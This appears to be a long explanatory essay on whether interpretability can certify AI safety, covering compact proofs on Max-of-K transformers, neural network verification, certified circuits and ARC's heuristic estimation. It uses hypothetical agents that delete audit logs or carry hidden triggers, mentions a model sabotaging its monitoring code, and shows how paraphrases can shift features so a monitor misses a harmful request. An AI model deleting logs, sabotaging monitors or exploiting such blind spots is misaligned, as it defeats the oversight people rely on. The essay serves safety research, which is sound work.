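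Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already given up on certification by full understanding. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he hoped interpretability would pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and other methods would fill the gaps. He is quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* as saying that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he didn't expect anything else to either. In its essay, the team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether this amounts to giving up, and says that near-complete reverse engineering isn't necessary for its actual goal of making advanced AI go well.

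The team thinks networks contain some legible structure, which drives the most important behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which it is willing to ignore or bound. Bounding the effect of the heuristics could be enough for certification, but ignoring them would leave the developer without an argument about rare failures.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days later, Gao published a defence of the ambitious programme. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a strange and often misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't.

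His second argument is that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Since future systems may look very different from current ones, he would rather have knowledge that carries over to them. He also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can measure whether circuits are faithful and make those tests harder as they improve. But a simpler result on a harder test looks no more impressive than earlier work, so he wants the field to reward rigour more.

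The most serious reply came from a commenter on Gao's essay, who argued that full understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about the model. Reality is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. Even with plenty of time for each question, the person would need to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer before they could be certain of it. The remaining option is a good heuristic argument, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the behaviour being explained had made the commenter less optimistic about those. The commenter added that anyone who settles for heuristic arguments might as well call the work pragmatic.

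This objection seems right about certainty, but it doesn't show that every claim requires understanding the whole model. In the second toy network, a bound on 1,000 weights ruled out deletion regardless of any structure hidden in the earlier layers. The objection is stronger against Gao's debugger, which would have to work for any question that came up.

Another commenter defended ambitious work because pragmatic methods are limited. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to change it, they create pressure for the model to hide whatever produced the signal. A deeper understanding could let them correct the cause and might be harder to evade. The commenter also said that an approach should count as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour. That standard is reasonable for a research programme, but it doesn't help a developer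 who has to decide about a model next month.

A mathematician asked whether every small region of inputs might have its own mechanistic explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. If so, certification could still be possible, since proofs like Gross's already split the inputs into cases, but there would have to be few enough regions to check.

### Complex systems and lost exceptions

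Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach is mistaken. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and produce behaviour that is hard to trace to any one of them. Weather is a similar case, and meteorologists don't predict it by following each molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph, because a model that could be described so briefly probably wouldn't need to be so large.

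Hendrycks and Hiscott add that compression loses exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. They also cite the field's record, including a study in which DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed a single task. The parts the researchers identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change traits such as honesty. They point out that models often keep the same overall behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, so individual parts may not reveal much.

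Olah had anticipated some of this, arguing that top-down research is easily misled because a network contains many things that correlate with whatever the researcher expects to find. He also thinks a theory of small parts can predict where a theory of large-scale behaviour breaks down. The ideal gas law, for example, works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that happens takes a finer theory. This is a good reply for safety, because the failures developers worry about are exceptions to a model's usual behaviour. In representation engineering, for instance, a direction that tracks honesty on most inputs may fail on a few.

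The argument from size is a weaker objection to certification than to human understanding, because a machine can check a certificate that no person could read. But the argument about exceptions applies fully to any explanation that gets shorter by leaving out rare cases.

### Whether proxy tasks displace understanding

Some critics of the pragmatic programme worry that it will stop producing understanding, because a method can improve a score without teaching anyone how the model works. Methods that examine a model's internals are often more laborious, yet under this programme they have to compete with simple methods that don't. If researchers keep only the methods that score best, they may abandon work that would have explained more but improved no score. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them, and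 asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only projects that would produce useful results within ten years.

DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers to find it. Successful predictions can also test understanding, such as predicting that removing the refusal direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its members disagree about how much to do. It argues that the field already does plenty of undirected research, because many researchers enjoy such work most.

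The team also warns that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss real deception. In the hidden-goal study, the researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the task amounted to a clever search. A proxy task shows whether a method worked on that task, but a certificate would also need an argument about the cases the task left out.

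### What each side is trying to explain

Gao aims to explain the network's entire algorithm, precisely enough that replacing the network's activations with the explanation's predictions doesn't worsen performance. For the agent, this would include how it recognises logs, chooses commands and does everything else. Such an explanation could inform all five forms of safety claim, though a *never* claim would still need proof that the explanation matches the network on every input.

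Enumerative safety requires less than complete reverse engineering. It involves identifying every feature that could lead to deletion and the circuits those features belong to, but the details of translation or arithmetic could remain unexplained once someone had shown that they don't matter. It still requires extreme precision, because one missing feature can make the conclusion false.

DeepMind's team would choose a narrower question, such as why the agent deleted a log in a particular test, and would judge the answer by whether it predicts what prevents the deletion. Nanda gives a similar example: if a model inserts a security flaw into code that monitors it, someone needs to determine whether it was confused or acting deliberately. An explanation of the log deletion can be valuable evidence about mechanism, but it does not bound how often the agent will delete logs.

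Hendrycks and Hiscott would look for a broad pattern in the activations, such as one for honesty or harmful intent, and try to adjust it directly. They aim to change the model's overall tendency, and they need only enough precision for the adjustment to work in tests. To support a claim about the *rate* of failure, they would have to measure how often the adjusted model still fails, which is again subject to the limits of testing.

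## Proofs built from explanations, and proofs about explanations

None of these approaches gives the developer a bound that holds on untested inputs, but a formal proof can. Researchers have tried to prove two kinds of claim. The first is that the network behaves well, for example that the agent deletes a log on at most one input in a million. An explanation can make such a proof shorter, but the conclusion is still about the network. The second is that an explanation matches the network, for example that a certain circuit always gives the same output as the whole agent. Proving this doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe, because a circuit could also match an agent that deletes logs.

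### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate those transformers are. Their theorems all have the form

average score of the network over 𝒟 ≥ b

The score can be any precisely defined quantity. If the score were 1 when the agent leaves a log intact and 0 when it deletes one, b = 0.999999 would be the developer's *rate* claim. Gross and colleagues used accuracy as the score, with every input equally likely.

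Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates b from the network's weights, and the argument shows that b never exceeds the true score, whatever the weights are. Researchers write the argument once, then complete the proof for a particular network by running the program on it. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in that run, because the written argument is tiny by comparison.

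A program that always outputs 0 gives a valid proof with almost no computation, but the bound is useless. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact score but takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation helps with the proofs in between by suggesting which details the program can skip. For anything it skips, the program uses the value that would lower the score most, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The bound therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may be loose.

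### A transformer that finds the largest number

The networks in the study take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, a task called Max-of-K, with K = 4. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all sequences right.

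The researchers reverse engineered one network by standard methods and checked that the explanation fitted the other networks. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets over 200,000 times as much as 30. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 contains only numbers that small. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

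They then wrote 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are variants of the shortest type, and ran them on all 151 networks.

| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% (exact) | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵, or 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹, or 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder worst cases | 34.9% | 2²¹, or 2 million |

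The **brute-force proof** runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and counts the right answers. It uses no explanation at all.

The **cubic proof** works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. For example, in the sequence 5, 20, 60, 31, the largest number is 60 and the last is 31. To cover this sequence, the program checks only simpler ones that contain 60, end in 31 and have at most one other number, such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 20, 20, 60, 31. A mixture of 5s and 20s can't push the average further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two can by itself, so if the network gets all the simpler sequences right, it also gets the original right. The program also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases to check. The proof is called cubic because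 the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, while the computation for brute force grows with the fifth power.

The **sub-cubic proofs** also use the fact that smaller numbers get much less attention, so it hardly matters which small numbers they are. For a given largest and last number, the program chooses a gap, say 5, and treats all numbers at least 5 below the largest as one group. It assumes that the head copies whichever member of the group would do the most damage. If the answer is still right, one check covers every sequence of that type. If a sequence contains a number inside the gap, such as 57 when the largest is 60, the program counts it as a mistake, although the network would almost certainly get it right. This is one reason the bound falls to 70.2%.

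The bound also depends on how the program combines its worst cases. Suppose one part of a network adds k to a score and another part subtracts k, where k depends on the input and lies between −10 and 10. The total is always 0. But if the program works out the worst case for each part separately, it gets a total of −20, because it uses k = −10 for the first part and k = 10 for the second. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the shared variation into one of the two parts before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the average bound was half as high and took almost the same amount of computation.

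### What the accuracy bound is worth

An accuracy bound of 95.3% allows mistakes on up to 4.7% of sequences, about 60 times the true error rate of 0.08%. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would usually give the accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, so for this claim ordinary testing is more precise and takes less work.

The proof does have two advantages over sampling: its bound doesn't depend on which sequences happen to be drawn, and the program identifies groups of sequences that the network is certain to get right. Within those groups the result is a *never* claim, which holds even if an attacker chooses the sequence. Gross and colleagues point out that they can use the bounds for separate groups to calculate a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences. That would help with a *shift* claim, though a distribution concentrated on the unproved 4.7% would get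 no useful guarantee.

The proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round. Hatfield-Dodds complained about this gap. Gross and colleagues left it to future work and expected that existing methods could close it.

### Why shorter proofs need more understanding

To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the free values it still has to calculate. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic ones 2¹² or 2¹³. Proofs that left fewer values unexplained were generally shorter.

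They didn't understand the parts they couldn't shorten. The network copies 64 different numbers through a space with only 32 dimensions, and they had no detailed account of how it does this, so the program had to multiply out the copying matrices in full.

A more faithful explanation also gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, which represents how large a number is. On average, this direction was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, but the ratio varied across networks. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds, although the relationship was fairly loose.

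Across all the strategies, however, the proofs that used more understanding gave worse bounds, because they compressed the network more and so lost detail. Bounds are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are of similar length. Gross and colleagues also say that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about these networks.

### Structureless noise

An explanation of the main pattern in a network's weights leaves out many small deviations from that pattern. Gross and colleagues call these deviations *structureless* when they have no apparent pattern of their own. The deviations usually cancel out when the network runs, but a proof can't rely on this without justification.

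Suppose an explanation of a deletion score leaves out 1,000 terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are independent, their total will typically be about 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.3 in size. In the worst case, every term is 0.01 and they add up to 10. Suppose the explained part of the score never exceeds −5.5, as in the network with the bias of −8. A typical total then leaves the network safe by a wide margin, since 5.5 is about 17 times its size. But a proof must allow for the worst case, and it fails because the score could then be as high as −5.5 + 10 = 4.5.

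The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. If each layer can multiply an error by at most 5, the worst-case bound for ten layers is a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, even if real errors hardly grow.

Gross and colleagues ran into this in their one-layer networks. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, and a simple approximation to the product has only a small error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but that was the computation they were trying to save. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small.

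### Longer inputs and other tasks

The same strategies work on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. A proof is therefore practical even though exhaustive testing is not, but the network is still tiny and the task is no harder to describe.

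Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross then applied the method to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Earlier teams had proposed conflicting mechanisms for such networks. Wu's team found additional structure, and proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained, using about a third of the computation brute force needs. The earlier explanations gave no useful bound by themselves. This is a good argument for using proofs to compare explanations, since a vague or incomplete account of the weights leads to a visibly weak bound.

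The Max-of-K networks have no MLPs, which perform much of the computation in a language model. Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied an MLP in a transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without working through each neuron on each input. The bound required a new mathematical insight, even though it covered only one layer performing one known operation. A language model has dozens of layers, and nobody has listed the operations they perform.

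Gross and colleagues described it as an open question whether the approach can scale to larger models.

### Whether proof is too strict a standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K study, has concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to rule out every coincidence, even those nobody has reason to expect. If 1,000 unrelated leftovers happen to cancel, there may be no underlying reason, and so no proof much shorter than adding them up. ARC would accept an argument that treats the leftovers as independent until someone finds a connection between them. It has used this approach to estimate the accuracy of a Max-of-K network.

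Gross and colleagues propose compact proofs as a measure of how good an explanation is, but don't claim to solve the problem of scaling interpretability. They think proving things about networks is hard because understanding them is hard, so a loose bound shows where that understanding is incomplete. They also suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions with ARC's typical-case ones.

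This seems a good answer for a researcher choosing between explanations, but it is less helpful to a developer, who needs a bound rather than a measure of how far away one is. ARC's alternative has its own weakness for safety claims, because a hidden trigger is the kind of unexpected connection that an assumption of independence would miss. A proof has to account for the trigger, but it may not produce a useful bound.

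### Neural network verification

Engineers were proving properties of neural networks long before compact proofs, mostly without explaining the networks. **Neural network verification** means trying to prove that no input in a given set leads to an output in a given unsafe set. The input set is usually a small region around one example, such as every image that differs from a given photo by at most a tiny amount at each pixel. Exact verification is NP-hard, so in the worst case its running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical verifiers therefore calculate a range that is certain to contain every output but may be too wide.

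For instance, suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes a = max(0, 2x − 1), which lies between 0 and 0.2. The network then outputs x − a. A simple verifier combines the extremes and gets an output range from 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The true range is 0.4 to 0.5, because a is large only when x is large. The wider range is still sound, so it is enough to prove that the output never falls below 0.1, but not that it never falls below 0.3. Better verifiers track some of these relationships between values.

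Researchers can use a verifier on an explanation by running the network and the explanation side by side and bounding the difference between their outputs.

### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image classifiers. A circuit is *input-robust* if, for every input z within a distance ε of one of the chosen examples,

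distance between circuit(z) and network(z) ≤ δ

Everything outside the circuit stays fixed at constant values such as zero. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, removing it only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still satisfies the inequality. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof, and measured how many of the resulting circuits satisfied the inequality over the whole region.

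| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average parts (sampled / proved) | Average time (sampled / proved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

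All of the proved circuits held, as the proofs guaranteed. They needed only slightly more parts than the sampled circuits, so the usual method had apparently left out a few parts that matter when the image changes a little.

Hadad and colleagues also address the choice of ablation, which can greatly change a circuit's score. A circuit is *patching-robust* if it still matches the network on the chosen examples when the parts outside it take any combination of values that the network would produce on some input in a region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits that the algorithm found with zero or mean ablation passed this stricter test. The certified version took up to an hour and a half per circuit, but it makes a faithfulness score much less arbitrary because the result no longer depends on one particular replacement value.

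Hadad and colleagues also study how small a circuit can be. Removing parts one at a time can leave unnecessary parts behind. For example, if a circuit that computes x₂ also contains two copies of x₁ that cancel, removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm. They prove that this can't happen if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, and that requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees that property under certain conditions on the regions and activations. Certification doesn't need the smallest circuit, but their method for finding it also identifies *blocking sets*, groups of parts such that no faithful circuit can leave out the whole group. The method therefore proves a form of necessity that intervention experiments can only suggest.

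*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that the circuit a discovery method finds will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset used to find it. This helps guard against reporting an accident of the data, but a method can still return the same incomplete circuit every time. The paper warns that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model.

Hadad and colleagues worked only with small vision models, and they note that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art ones.

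### Certified replacement models

For language models, researchers mostly derive explanations from sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for parts of the network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these explanations still hold after small changes in wording. They used nine sets of autoencoders or transcoders across five open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-2, two of Google's Gemma models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning.

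For each sentence, they generated paraphrases and recorded the model's activations at one word. They drew a box around these activations and searched it for the point that changed the 20 most active features the most. When the paraphrases replaced only one word with a synonym, the reported overlap corresponds to 11 to 18 of the 20 features surviving, averaged across layers. When another model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap corresponds to 5 to 14. GPT-2's autoencoders had the lowest overlap for both kinds of paraphrase.

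In the main example, a user asks how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" in the prompt is one of the changes that define the box, and the search found a point in the box where none of those four features remained in the top eight. A monitor that relied on them might let the request through.

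These results probably overstate how fragile explanations are to real paraphrases. The search could choose any point in the box, and possibly no sentence produces that point. The model's output may also change there, in which case the features should change too. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and found that GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed on 21% of the one-word paraphrases.

They then used a verifier to certify how closely each stand-in matches the part it replaces. For every point in the box, the certificate guarantees that no coordinate of the stand-in's output differs from the original by more than δ. A search for bad points gives a lower limit on the true worst case, and the verifier gives an upper limit. In an early layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median limits were:

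| Paraphrases | Largest difference found by search | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rewritten | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The certified bound is about four times the largest known difference for single synonyms and about ten times for full rewrites. The stand-ins became less faithful in later layers of all the models. The differences found by search also increased in those layers, so the decline wasn't only due to a weakness of the verifier.

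Ladner and Althoff reduced the certified limit by about 90% by retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the verifier's output range. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, an average of 14 at a time, down from 74. But the median limit was still about 50, while the boxes for that layer typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres. For at least a quarter of the sentences, the limit was above 800. Of the top 20 features, the verifier could guarantee only two or three would stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

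The certificates also cover only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build each box from activations they have observed, so a paraphrase they didn't try could fall outside it. To certify the whole model, they would have to show that every output from one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's layer 6, and making them larger would loosen the limits further.

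Palumbo and colleagues take a less demanding approach in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which gives axioms that an explanation of a network should satisfy. The axioms are based on abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis that describes approximately what each step of a program does. Each step of the explanation has to match the corresponding part of the network, both on its own and when combined with the steps before it. Replacing the part with its description should also leave the output nearly unchanged. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a transformer that solves small logic problems. The axioms allow a small rate of failure, which researchers estimate from samples, so passing them is a statistical result, not a guarantee over a region. They are useful mainly because they define exactly what "matches" means at each step.

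### A certified explanation of an unsafe network

A circuit can be certified as perfectly faithful to a network over a region of inputs even if the network has a trigger outside that region. Take the toy network that deletes a file when the file's first twenty bits are all 1, and suppose a researcher certifies the circuit that counts the last ten bits. The certificate covers every input that differs by at most 0.1 in each bit from an ordinary file, and fifteen of that file's first twenty bits are 1. Within this region, the highest possible sum of the first twenty bits is 15 × 1.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 17. The trigger neuron activates only when the sum is above 19, so it stays at 0 throughout the region and the circuit matches the network exactly.

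Even inside the certified region, the developer would need a separate proof that the explanation itself describes safe behaviour. The certified error would also have to be smaller than the safety margin. Suppose a model reads its deletion score from 2,048 activations, with weights that average 0.02 in size. If each activation can be off by 0.225, the score can be off by

0.225 × 2,048 × 0.02 ≈ 9.2

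The explanation would have to keep the score below −9.2 on every log. In Llama 3.2 1B, the limit of 0.225 applies to an early layer. More than a dozen layers follow it, so the error could also grow before it reaches the output, as structureless noise does.

Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement model can also match the original closely and still lack a feature for something dangerous. If the missing feature has only a small effect on the activations, the error from omitting it can fit within δ.

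If a verifier can already handle the network over the region, the developer could use it to check directly whether the agent ever deletes a log there, without the explanation. A certified explanation would be more useful for a claim about *mechanism*, such as that the agent spares these files because it recognises them as logs, since no proof about outputs alone can settle that.

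## Heuristic explanations that estimate instead of prove

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the effect of a network's many small interactions, whereas a proof has to assume the worst about them. Its researchers assume that the network's parts are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, then calculate a best guess. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this a **heuristic explanation**. The estimate is *defeasible*, meaning that later findings can overturn it.

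For audit logs, a heuristic explanation might estimate one deletion in 50 million runs. This estimate could support a *rate* claim but could not establish a *never* claim, and the true rate could be higher.

### Assuming no structure

Nobody has proved that 0 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of pi in the long run. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that might favour some digits over others. But someone who treats the digits as random will estimate 1/10, and would revise that estimate if anyone found a pattern. ARC thinks proofs about large networks often face the same obstacle, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent.

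Interpretability researchers already reason this way. In an image classifier, they may find that an early curve detector activates a later one. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, they would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. They instead assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn this habit into a general method. They presume that two quantities are independent unless someone gives an argument to the contrary, a principle they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao. For two events, this gives

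P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

If two safety checks each fail once in 1,000 runs, the first estimate assumes the failures are independent and predicts that both checks fail together once in a million runs. Learning that they rely on the same feature should raise that estimate, to as much as one in 1,000.

Mathematicians use similar arguments for statements they can't prove. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one by Erdős and Ulam for Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. In a simplified version, there are about N³ ways to choose three numbers of size up to N, and aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ falls somewhere in a range of about Nⁿ values. If it landed at random, it would be exactly 0 about once in Nⁿ tries, so we should expect roughly

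N³ / Nⁿ = N³⁻ⁿ

solutions of around that size. When n is 5, this is 1/N², so any solutions are probably small enough to find by direct search. But when n is 3, the formula predicts about one solution each time N doubles, and therefore infinitely many. In fact there are none, as Euler proved. Cubes have structure that the estimate ignores, and anyone who learns about that structure has to revise it.

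Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator* as a procedure that would make such revisions systematically. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sensible uses of the presumption but not spurious ones. This matters for certification because a developer might point out only the connections that make an agent look safer. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it predicts that another argument will raise its estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

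The presumption can greatly change the result. In the earlier example, a proof failed because 1,000 unexplained terms could in principle add up to 10, and any total above 5.5 was unsafe. If the terms are independent and average zero, the chance of exceeding 5.5 is below one in 10⁶⁵, by a standard inequality. But this estimate holds only if no hidden neuron can push every term to its maximum at once. If one can, the chance is equal to how often that neuron activates.

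### Surprise accounting

ARC measures how much an explanation explains by asking how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The measure is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the explanation's free choices, or equivalently the things in it that just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour is to occur by chance if the explanation is right. These correspond to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound, but the two terms are both in bits, so they can be added.

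ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves each contain a tree of seven AND or OR gates that takes all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

*With no explanation*, we treat the output on each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs as a fair coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

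*The final gate is an OR gate*, which outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

*The NOT gates follow a pattern.* Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore start from opposite values, with a correlation of −1. Suppose a top gate receives a and b, and its counterpart receives NOT a and NOT b. If each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, both output TRUE an eighth of the time on average. Independent gates would do so a quarter of the time, so the correlation is now −0.5. It halves again at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final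 gate, which then outputs TRUE with probability

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

Checking the 15 pairs of connections costs 15 bits, and the total barely improves.

*The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.* Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, which makes the final output TRUE. Checking the seven pairs of gates adds 7 more bits and leaves no surprise.

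| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation counts as complete because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. Barring a fluke, there is nothing else to find. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here, a random circuit of this shape would pass all 23 checks about once in eight million tries (2²³), so the designer's construction supplied about 23 bits of optimisation.

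The last explanation is a proof, but a complete explanation doesn't have to be. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, the best explanation might treat its output as random.

This also answers whether a lookup table can be an explanation. Suppose a network correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits. If the questions ask whether numbers are even, a description of how the network checks the last digit would be far shorter, so the table is a poor explanation. If they ask whether 1,000 people were born on an even day of the month, the network has probably memorised the answers, in which case the table is as good as any explanation.

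Surprise accounting can also give much more weight to rare exceptions than an average score does. The toy network with the 20-bit trigger deletes a file on 1,024 of its 2³⁰ inputs. An explanation that ignores the trigger and treats deletion as a random event with probability 2⁻²⁰ leaves about 22,000 bits of surprise about which inputs cause it. Describing the trigger neuron might take only a few dozen bits. But nobody can calculate the 22,000 bits without knowing what the network does on all 2³⁰ inputs. And if researchers only tried to explain the network's high average accuracy, an explanation that left out the trigger would do almost as well as one that included it.

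### An estimate for Max-of-K

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied these ideas to a transformer that finds the largest of ten whole numbers between 1 and 64, much like the networks Gross and colleagues studied. He estimated its *soft accuracy*, the average probability it gives to the right answer.

His program describes each internal quantity by ten averages, one for the lowest tenth of its values, one for the next tenth and so on, and calculates how these change from one step to the next without running the network on any inputs. The calculation of the attention scores before normalisation is almost entirely exact. To turn them into attention weights, the program has to add up scores for different positions, which it treats as independent. It also assumes independence when it combines the terms that contribute to each possible answer.

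The estimate was 0.99992, compared with a true value of 0.99990, and took about three seconds. This is far closer than the compact proofs came, although their bounds were guaranteed. But the implied average probability of a wrong answer is 0.00008 instead of 0.00010, which is about 20% too low.

Gabriel Wu then added random noise to every weight and repeated the estimate on 100 noisy versions of the network. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, which made the networks look better than they were. A proof can only err in the other direction. Wu hadn't calculated the total surprise of his explanation, but he strongly suspected that it was too high for the explanation to count as complete.

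### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats an explanation of a network's performance as a *mechanistic estimate* of that performance, a number deduced from the network's structure rather than extrapolated from sampled outputs. The small networks that ARC released in January 2026 have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each learned one simple task.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a question about prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, checks 1,000 of them, and finds that 600 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. Mechanistic estimation counts those 1,000 results but treats the remaining billion or so numbers as evenly split, which gives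 about 50.00001%. The rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. By this rule, the developer's 10,000 clean test runs provide almost no evidence about the agent's other runs.

ARC defines *full understanding* of a network as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. It also uses an easier test, which is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. (The *matching sampling principle* is roughly the conjecture that such an estimate always exists.)

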